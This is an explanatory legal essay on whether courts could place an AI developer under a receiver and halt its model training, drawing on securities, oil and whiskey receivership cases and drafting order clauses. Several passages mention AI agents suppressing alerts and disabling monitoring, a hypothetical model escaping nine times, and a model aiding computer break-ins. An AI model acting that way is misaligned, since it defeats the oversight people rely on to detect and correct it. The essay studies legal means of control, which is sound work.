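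The judge could forbid Larkfield to train or run the new model until outside experts had approved its test environment, and could appoint a monitor with access to the company's logs and computing records. If Larkfield has always obeyed court orders, the FTC would struggle to show that these measures are inadequate. Its best argument is that honest managers may be unable to control their systems. According to Boone, Bonta said that OpenAI found in the fall of 2026 that agents working inside the company could suppress alerts and disable monitoring. If agents can interfere with the logs, a monitor who relies on those records may miss the next escape.

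The argument is serious, but it is a better reason to switch the model off than to change who runs the company. A receiver would depend on the same logs and engineers as the managers he replaced and would know less about the systems. An injunction that keeps the model off until the monitoring works would deal with the danger more directly.

The danger would matter most under the last condition. If the new model could plausibly kill thousands of people, the benefit of taking control might well outweigh the harm to Larkfield's staff, customers and shareholders. But a plaintiff must satisfy all three conditions, so even an extreme danger would not make up for lacking an interest in property.

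Lying to investors brings Larkfield much closer to a receivership. The parent company received the $5 billion, so the whole company is eligible under the received-or-benefited rule, and the investors now have an interest that a receiver could protect. But the money is in the bank, so the judge could order Larkfield to set aside the full $5 billion, which would leave it $15 billion. The judge could also order it to correct the registration statement and keep the executives who lied from working on its disclosures. Unless someone is moving the money or destroying evidence, those orders protect the investors at much less cost than a receiver would.

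The result would change if Larkfield's managers broke the orders. Suppose the chief executive deletes the reports of the nine escapes, lies to the monitor, and starts copying the model weights to an affiliate overseas. Larkfield spent some of the investors' money on training that model, and the model could lose most of its value if the weights leaked. The milder remedies would have failed, as they had in Timothy Barton's case. If the SEC had already won an injunction, it could also use the lighter test from *First Financial*. The judge could then reasonably appoint a receiver over a solvent AI developer. The fraud and the defiance would be the legal basis, and the danger would be an additional reason.

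The truthful Larkfield would face a greater risk of receivership in a California court, because section 17203 does not require an interest in property. If the attorney general proved that the testing was a public nuisance or broke some other law, the dispute would be over whether a receiver was necessary to stop it. Larkfield could still avoid a receiver by obeying an injunction. If it could not or would not obey one, the judge could appoint a receiver even though Larkfield had never misled an investor.

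### Published proposals

Nobody appears to have published a proposal to put an AI developer into receivership for endangering the public. People who write about government control of AI have discussed licenses, inspectors inside the labs, government seats on company boards and outright public ownership. The legal literature on receivers is mostly about fraud and debt.

The nearest published work, the law firm Spencer Fane's article *The New Distressed Asset*, advises on the bankruptcy of AI companies. It argues that their most valuable property may never appear on a balance sheet. Examples include archives of staff discussions, records of how engineers made technical decisions, and people's feedback on the company's models, all of which another developer might buy as training data. The article focuses on getting a good price for this material. A receiver appointed for public safety would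 have to consider whether a sale might also pass on dangerous knowledge.

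## Whether a receiver would halt a company's work or keep it running

Putting an AI developer under a receiver would not by itself stop the company from training new models. The receiver takes over the managers' powers and must use them as the court's order directs. Most orders require the receiver to preserve the property for the investors and creditors who have claims on it. In *Securities and Exchange Commission v. Christopher A. Faulkner, et al.*, a case against an oil promoter and two of his companies, the U.S. District Court in Dallas gave the receiver's purpose as "marshaling and preserving all assets", where marshaling means gathering them together.

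That instruction can lead a receiver to close a business or to run it. The *Receivership Sourcebook* notes that receivers often have to run businesses, sometimes only until they can liquidate them. Ralph Janvey closed almost all of Stanford's American offices because they could not survive without the fraud, whereas Timothy Barton's hotel and apartment complexes needed someone to manage them. In both cases the decision depended on what would protect the property's value, not on whether the work was dangerous.

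A receiver who is unsure what his order allows can ask the judge for instructions. Bradley Sharp did this after a court appointed him on April 1, 2019, as receiver for Direct Lending Investments, a California firm whose funds invested in loans. The judge gave him standing authority to settle claims and accept discounts of up to $100,000.

Sharp was still winding the firm down seven years later. In *Twenty-Ninth Status Report of Permanent Receiver Bradley D. Sharp* (Sharp, 2026), he reported collecting about $252 million on loans and investments that the firm had valued at $789.6 million. He had let the last employee go at the end of 2025, and he planned to hold $34.7 million until 2029 unless the tax authorities cleared the firm's past returns sooner. A lender can still collect its existing loans after it stops lending, but an AI developer would probably lose more by stopping, because its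 models lose value as competitors release better ones.

### Orders that stopped a business

On April 16, 1966, a federal judge in New York appointed a receiver over S & P National, its subsidiary, and that subsidiary's own subsidiary. The same order forbade the three companies to trade securities, dispose of assets or do any business in interstate commerce. All three had acted as investment companies for years without the registration that the Investment Company Act of 1940 required. S & P had about 600 stockholders but had not held a meeting of them for eleven years, until it hurriedly held one on the day the judge was to hear the SEC's request.

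In *Securities and Exchange Commission v. S & P National Corporation* (1966), the companies argued that the trial judge should only have forbidden further violations of the 1940 Act. The Second Circuit kept his broader ban but let the companies start preparing a liquidation plan that might save tax. Holding securities was their only real business, so the ban did little more than keep the managers away from those securities. The court also approved the receiver, whose main task was to bring the companies into compliance, find out their true condition and preserve their assets. It said it might have ruled differently if the only aim had been a quick liquidation.

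The ban applied to the companies, but the receiver could still act. One of the companies owned 479,730 shares of Great American Industries, and the share price had risen from $2.75 to more than $12 in two months. The receiver asked to sell the shares before the price fell, and the judge agreed five days after appointing him. By analogy, a similar order would stop an AI developer's old managers from training a model, but the receiver could still ask the court to let him finish the model if that would make it worth more.

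The case is a weak precedent for halting a large working company. The three companies had almost no operations to interrupt, and the 1940 Act expressly let a court take possession of an unregistered investment company. In *Securities and Exchange Commission v. American Board of Trade Inc* (1984), the same appeals court reversed an injunction against a New York firm that had sold unregistered short-term notes. The court said the injunction "went far beyond any misconduct that was proved". A judge who found that an AI developer had tested one model carelessly would therefore have trouble justifying a ban on all its research.

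The American Board of Trade was back in court two years later, in much worse condition. Its debts and those of an affiliate exceeded their assets by at least $35 million, and they were covering their losses by selling more notes. The trial judge, Shirley Kram, tried several milder orders before she handed over control:

- On May 30, 1986, she forbade the firm to sell new notes or redeem old ones, although an appeal suspended this order until July.
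- On August 8 she froze the assets of the note program.
- On August 15 she required a special master, a person whom a judge appoints to investigate or supervise, to approve the companies' checks.
- On September 2 she put the special master, Milton Gould, in full control as receiver.

She took the last step because Arthur Economou, who controlled the firm with his wife, had kept redeeming notes and had spent frozen money on a bulletin attacking the SEC. In October she held him in contempt, ordered him to repay $182,800 and fined him $2,000.

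Gould found that the companies had about $30 million in assets and $85 million in debts. He recommended dissolving them, and Judge Kram agreed in February 1987. In *Securities and Exchange Commission v. The American Board of Trade, Inc* (1987), the Second Circuit upheld the receivership and the contempt findings but said it was "disturbed" by the liquidation, because Kram was handling thousands of claims and ranking creditors without a bankruptcy judge's experience or the guidance of the Bankruptcy Code. The court told the SEC's lawyers to warn trial judges about these problems in future cases.

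But the Second Circuit also admitted that it had never overturned or changed a receivership order for this reason, because the liquidations had usually been nearly complete by the time it saw them. So the law favors preserving a company, but appeals have usually been too slow to stop a receiver from breaking one up. The same delay would probably protect a receiver who closed an AI developer's research division or sold its models.

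### An oil company under a receiver

Burton Wiand spent more than six years running Quest Energy, a small oil and gas company in Texas. He was already the receiver in the SEC's case against Arthur Nadel, who had run a Ponzi scheme through hedge funds. Quest had received at least $5.1 million of the scheme's money, which supplied 80 percent of its initial capital, so on May 24, 2013, the judge added Quest to the receivership.

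Wiand dismissed the two managers, Paul Downey and his son Jeff, and kept a supervisor and two field workers. Quest had $22,113.27 in the bank and was producing less than seven barrels of oil a day. It was also about to lose its license to operate. The Texas Railroad Commission, which regulates the state's oil and gas industry, refused to renew the license because of violations at the company's wells.

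Wiand hired lawyers and a consultant, plugged some wells, corrected false production reports and persuaded the commission to renew the license. After simple repairs, output rose to about 30 barrels a day, as he described in *The Receiver's Second Interim Report on Quest Energy Management Group, Inc* (Wiand, 2014). In its first eleven months under him, Quest took in $954,488.86 and could pay its operating expenses.

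The state regulator threatened to stop Quest's wells. The receiver, Wiand, worked to keep them running because his job was to preserve the company's value. If a state required a license to train large AI models, a receiver would presumably need one too, but would have the same incentive as Wiand to get it and continue the company's work.

The Downeys appealed in Quest's name, although the order had forbidden them to act for the company without Wiand's permission. The Eleventh Circuit dismissed the appeal for that reason in September 2014, in *United States Securities & Exchange Commission v. Quest Energy Management Group, Inc* (2014). The Downeys could have appealed as individuals or asked the trial judge for permission to use the company's name. Their appeal still delayed the sale of Quest. In May the trial judge had refused to let Wiand hire a firm to find a buyer, because the judge believed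 he had no authority over the matter until the appeal ended. Wiand got permission in November.

Finding a buyer took almost five more years. In July 2019, Wiand asked the court to let him sell nearly all of Quest's assets to Archer Petroleum for $1 million (*Receiver’s Verified Motion for Approval of Private Sale of Assets*, Wiand, 2019). The judge in *Securities and Exchange Commission v. Nadel et al* (U.S. District Court for the Middle District of Florida) approved the sale on August 9, but Archer refused to complete it. According to *Receiver’s Unopposed Motion to Vacate Order* (Wiand, 2019), Archer got back its $100,000 deposit that December and Wiand remained in control. Quest's revenue never exceeded its operating costs by much during those years. A receiver can end up managing a company for a long time because nobody buys it.

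### A distiller and its founders' bankruptcy filing

Farm Credit Mid-America, a lender to the Tennessee whiskey company Uncle Nearest, asked for a receivership over the company. It alleged that Uncle Nearest owed more than $65 million on a credit line but had enough collateral to support only about $44 million. It also objected that borrowed money had been used to buy a property on Martha's Vineyard through an entity outside the loan agreement. A federal judge appointed Phillip Young as receiver on August 22, 2025.

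Young was optimistic at first, reporting in October that the company could reorganize "as a going concern" (a working business), according to TheGrio's *Receiver reports Uncle Nearest has ‘very good’ chance of recovery* (2025). Early the next year, he reported that it was insolvent and losing about $100,000 a month, and that bidders valued its assets at less than its secured debt, the Miami Herald found in newly unsealed court papers. He also warned that Farm Credit might stop funding the company. The judge kept the receivership in place and put the company's liabilities at about $207.9 million, according to Just Drinks' *Uncle Nearest to remain under court control*. The founders, Fawn and Keith Weaver, said the claims of insolvency were part of a smear campaign by the lender, according to Bloomberg Government's *Whiskey Maker Uncle Nearest Files Bankruptcy as CEO Sues Lender*.

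On March 17, 2026, Fawn Weaver tried to put the company into Chapter 11, a form of bankruptcy in which a company's managers usually stay in charge while it reorganizes. A bankruptcy court dismissed the case two days later. DLA Piper's *Receivership Order precludes whiskey maker’s effort to obtain bankruptcy relief* (2026) explains that an ordinary receivership does not necessarily prevent managers from filing for bankruptcy. But this order gave Young all the powers of the officers and directors and expressly authorized him to file. The court reasoned that the company could still file for bankruptcy, and the order had only changed who could decide to. An order that barred bankruptcy altogether might have conflicted with federal law.

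A receiver without such a clause can lose control of the company. In 2025 the Third Circuit, the federal appeals court that covers Delaware, ruled on the bankruptcy of Whittaker Clark & Daniels, a former talc supplier. A South Carolina court had given a receiver power over all the company's assets, but the board put the company into bankruptcy in New Jersey without consulting him. According to the law firm Stradley's *Receiverships Are on the Rise. But Are They Bankruptcy-Proof?*, the Third Circuit allowed the filing because the receivership order covered the company's assets and not its corporate decisions. The court added that only a company's home state may govern its internal affairs.

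That ruling could matter in California's suit against OpenAI, whose main operating company is incorporated in Delaware. A receiver appointed by a California judge might need a Delaware court order to keep the board from filing for bankruptcy. A federal receiver would probably have an easier time, as Young's case suggests.

Young has kept Uncle Nearest operating while he looks for a buyer. In June 2026 he signed a non-binding letter of intent to sell the brand and the distillery (The Spirits Business, *Uncle Nearest finds buyer*, 2026). A deal with an unnamed buyer later fell through, and talks were continuing in mid-October (Holland, *Sale talks for Uncle Nearest assets continue, receiver says*, 2026). Williams wrote that Young was finding the business increasingly difficult to run (*Sale of Uncle Nearest ‘close’ to materializing*). Later in October, the judge rejected Fawn Weaver's attempt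 to stop a possible sale (Holland, *US judge rejects bid to halt possible Uncle Nearest assets sale*, 2026).

### Why a receiver might stop AI development

No court appears to have put a leading AI developer into receivership, so any prediction about one has to be inferred from cases about oil, whiskey and securities. The argument that a receiver would stop development starts with his control of the developer's money and passwords. Training a large model can occupy thousands of chips for weeks or months, and engineers have to watch the run and restart it when machines fail. A receiver with that control could stop the run by withholding approval.

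A receiver might pause training out of ordinary caution, even if nobody had mentioned safety. A large training run costs a great deal and may produce a disappointing model. If the receiver spent investors' money on a failure, they could object when he next asked the judge to approve his fees. Pausing while he worked out what the company owned and owed would be easier to defend.

The judge could also forbid training outright in an injunction issued alongside the appointment, as in the S & P case. Anyone bound by the injunction who secretly started a run would risk a fine or jail for contempt. But contempt requires a specific order, as in *Netsphere*. Economou argued that Kram's ban did not clearly cover notes that investors had asked to redeem before it took effect. He lost, but an AI developer could make the same argument about a training run already under way, so the judge should specify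 in the injunction whether such a run must stop.

It should also define training. Engineers train large new models from scratch, but they also use short training runs to fix faults in existing ones. If an injunction banned both, the receiver might be unable to repair a model that had started helping people break into computers. If it banned only runs that used more than a certain amount of computation, the developer's staff might still make an existing model considerably more capable with many smaller runs.

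### Why a receiver might continue the work or sell it

A receiver whose job is to preserve value would have good reasons to keep an AI developer working. Spencer Fane points out that a trained model may be a failed developer's most valuable asset. The firm ranks unexpired contracts for servers and computing power close behind the company's data. A model loses value as competitors overtake it, and the developer may have to pay for reserved chips even if they sit idle. Shareholders of a solvent developer could therefore argue that a long pause was wasting the property the receiver was supposed to protect.

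Customers would also press the receiver to keep the company running. A hospital or software company that had built a product on the developer's models would want the models to keep working, and might sue if they stopped. Lenders who had financed data centers would want the revenue. Farm Credit, a lender to Uncle Nearest, could pressure Young, the receiver, because the company needed Farm Credit's money. An AI developer that had stopped selling its services might soon depend on its lenders in the same way.

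A sale could end the receiver's role without ending the work. The buyer would get the weights and perhaps the engineers, and the original injunction might not bind it. The sale could be complicated by licenses for training data, which Spencer Fane warns may let the data's owners cancel if the developer becomes insolvent. It adds that no court has decided whether the model would then be legal to use. But that uncertainty is more likely to lower the price than to keep every buyer away.

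The federal rules on receivers' sales are about price. As Wiand explained in his motion to sell Quest, a judge who approves a private sale of land must normally obtain three appraisals and may not accept less than two-thirds of the appraised value. The judge also may not confirm the sale if someone else makes a genuine offer at least 10 percent higher. The same rules apply to other kinds of property unless the judge orders otherwise. For Quest, the judge accepted one valuation by a petroleum engineer instead of three appraisals. A judge could likewise change the rules for model weights, but under the standard rules a careful buyer could lose to a reckless one who offered 10 percent more.

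Under an ordinary order, the receiver would probably keep selling access to existing models, delay the largest training runs while studying the company, and then ask the judge what to do. If the company proved healthy, the receiver would have a strong financial argument for resuming the training runs. An ordinary receivership might therefore delay dangerous development, but it would not reliably stop it.

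### Rented computers, outside copies, staff and expertise

Even a judge who wanted to stop the work would face practical problems that a whiskey company does not present. A cloud provider may own many of the chips an AI developer uses. A clause like the one in the Wencke case could keep the provider from canceling its contract, but the receiver might also need the provider, for example, to end one training run while keeping the customer service running and preserving the stored weights. The judge would have to write those instructions with the provider's engineers, and the provider could ask for a hearing first.

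Some copies of the models may be outside the receiver's control. Cloud companies sell access to other developers' models through their own services, and their contracts may give them rights that continue after the receiver takes over. The receiver could ask the judge to order a cloud company to stop using its copy, but that company is separate from the developer and may not have broken any law. If the developer has published a model's weights for anyone to download, no court order can recover them.

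Copies abroad would be harder still to control, as Janvey's conflict with the Antiguan liquidators suggests. Sharp has a better arrangement because he is both the receiver in California and a joint official liquidator of Direct Lending's feeder fund in the Cayman Islands. An AI developer's receiver could seek a similar appointment wherever the company kept its weights, but the foreign court would have to agree.

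Employees can resign, and they can refuse to answer questions if the answers might incriminate them. When Wiand's lawyer questioned Paul Downey under oath, Downey refused to answer without immunity from prosecution, and Jeff Downey's lawyer said Jeff would not testify either. Wiand could still inspect the wells and hire people who understood them. A receiver over an AI developer might find that the few people who could explain its newest systems had left, worked for competitors or were under investigation.

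The judge would have no engineers of her own. A technical special master could approve training runs for her, much as Gould approved checks for Kram at the American Board of Trade before she gave him control of the companies. But deciding whether a run is dangerous is much harder than deciding whether a company should pay a bill, and experts may disagree. The special master would also need access to the developer's logs to detect runs that nobody had submitted for approval.

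### The clauses an order would need

An order meant to stop AI development could take much of its wording from older cases, but not all of it.

| Clause | Closest precedent | How well it fits |
|---|---|---|
| The receiver holds all the powers of the officers and directors, and only he may file for bankruptcy | Uncle Nearest | Closely, at least in federal court |
| The former managers may not act in the company's name | Quest Energy | Closely |
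| Nobody, including the receiver, may carry out specified kinds of training without the judge's permission | The ban on business in the S & P case | Partly, because those companies had almost no operations |
| A technical special master approves permitted training runs and inspects the logs | Gould's approval of checks | Partly, because the judgment is much harder |
| Cloud providers stop specified runs, preserve the weights and do not cancel their contracts | The ban on canceling agreements in the Wencke case | Only for the contracts |
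| Partners disclose their copies of the models and stop using them | Orders to surrender assets and records | Weakly, if the partner has its own rights |
| The receiver may not sell or license the weights unless the judge finds the buyer safe | The judge's power to set different sale rules | Only for the procedure |
| Safety takes priority over the value of the estate | None apparent | |

The order should also prevent creditors from forcing the company into bankruptcy. The Second Circuit upheld such a clause in the Wextrust case, but Brown notes that the court called this a power "to be exercised cautiously".

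The last clause in the table would change the receiver's job most. Without it, the receiver would have to weigh the danger of a training run against the money the run might bring in, and the usual duty of a receiver would favor the money. But a judge could justify the clause only if the lawsuit concerned the danger itself, as a public nuisance claim does.

The judge would also have to specify in the order how the ban could end. In the S & P case, the Second Circuit wanted the injunction and receivership to be "as short-lived as possible". The judge could let training resume once the special master had confirmed that the developer's test environment was secure, and could require a new hearing every few months until then. Without such terms, the company's shareholders would have a strong argument on appeal that a temporary order had permanently closed a lawful business.
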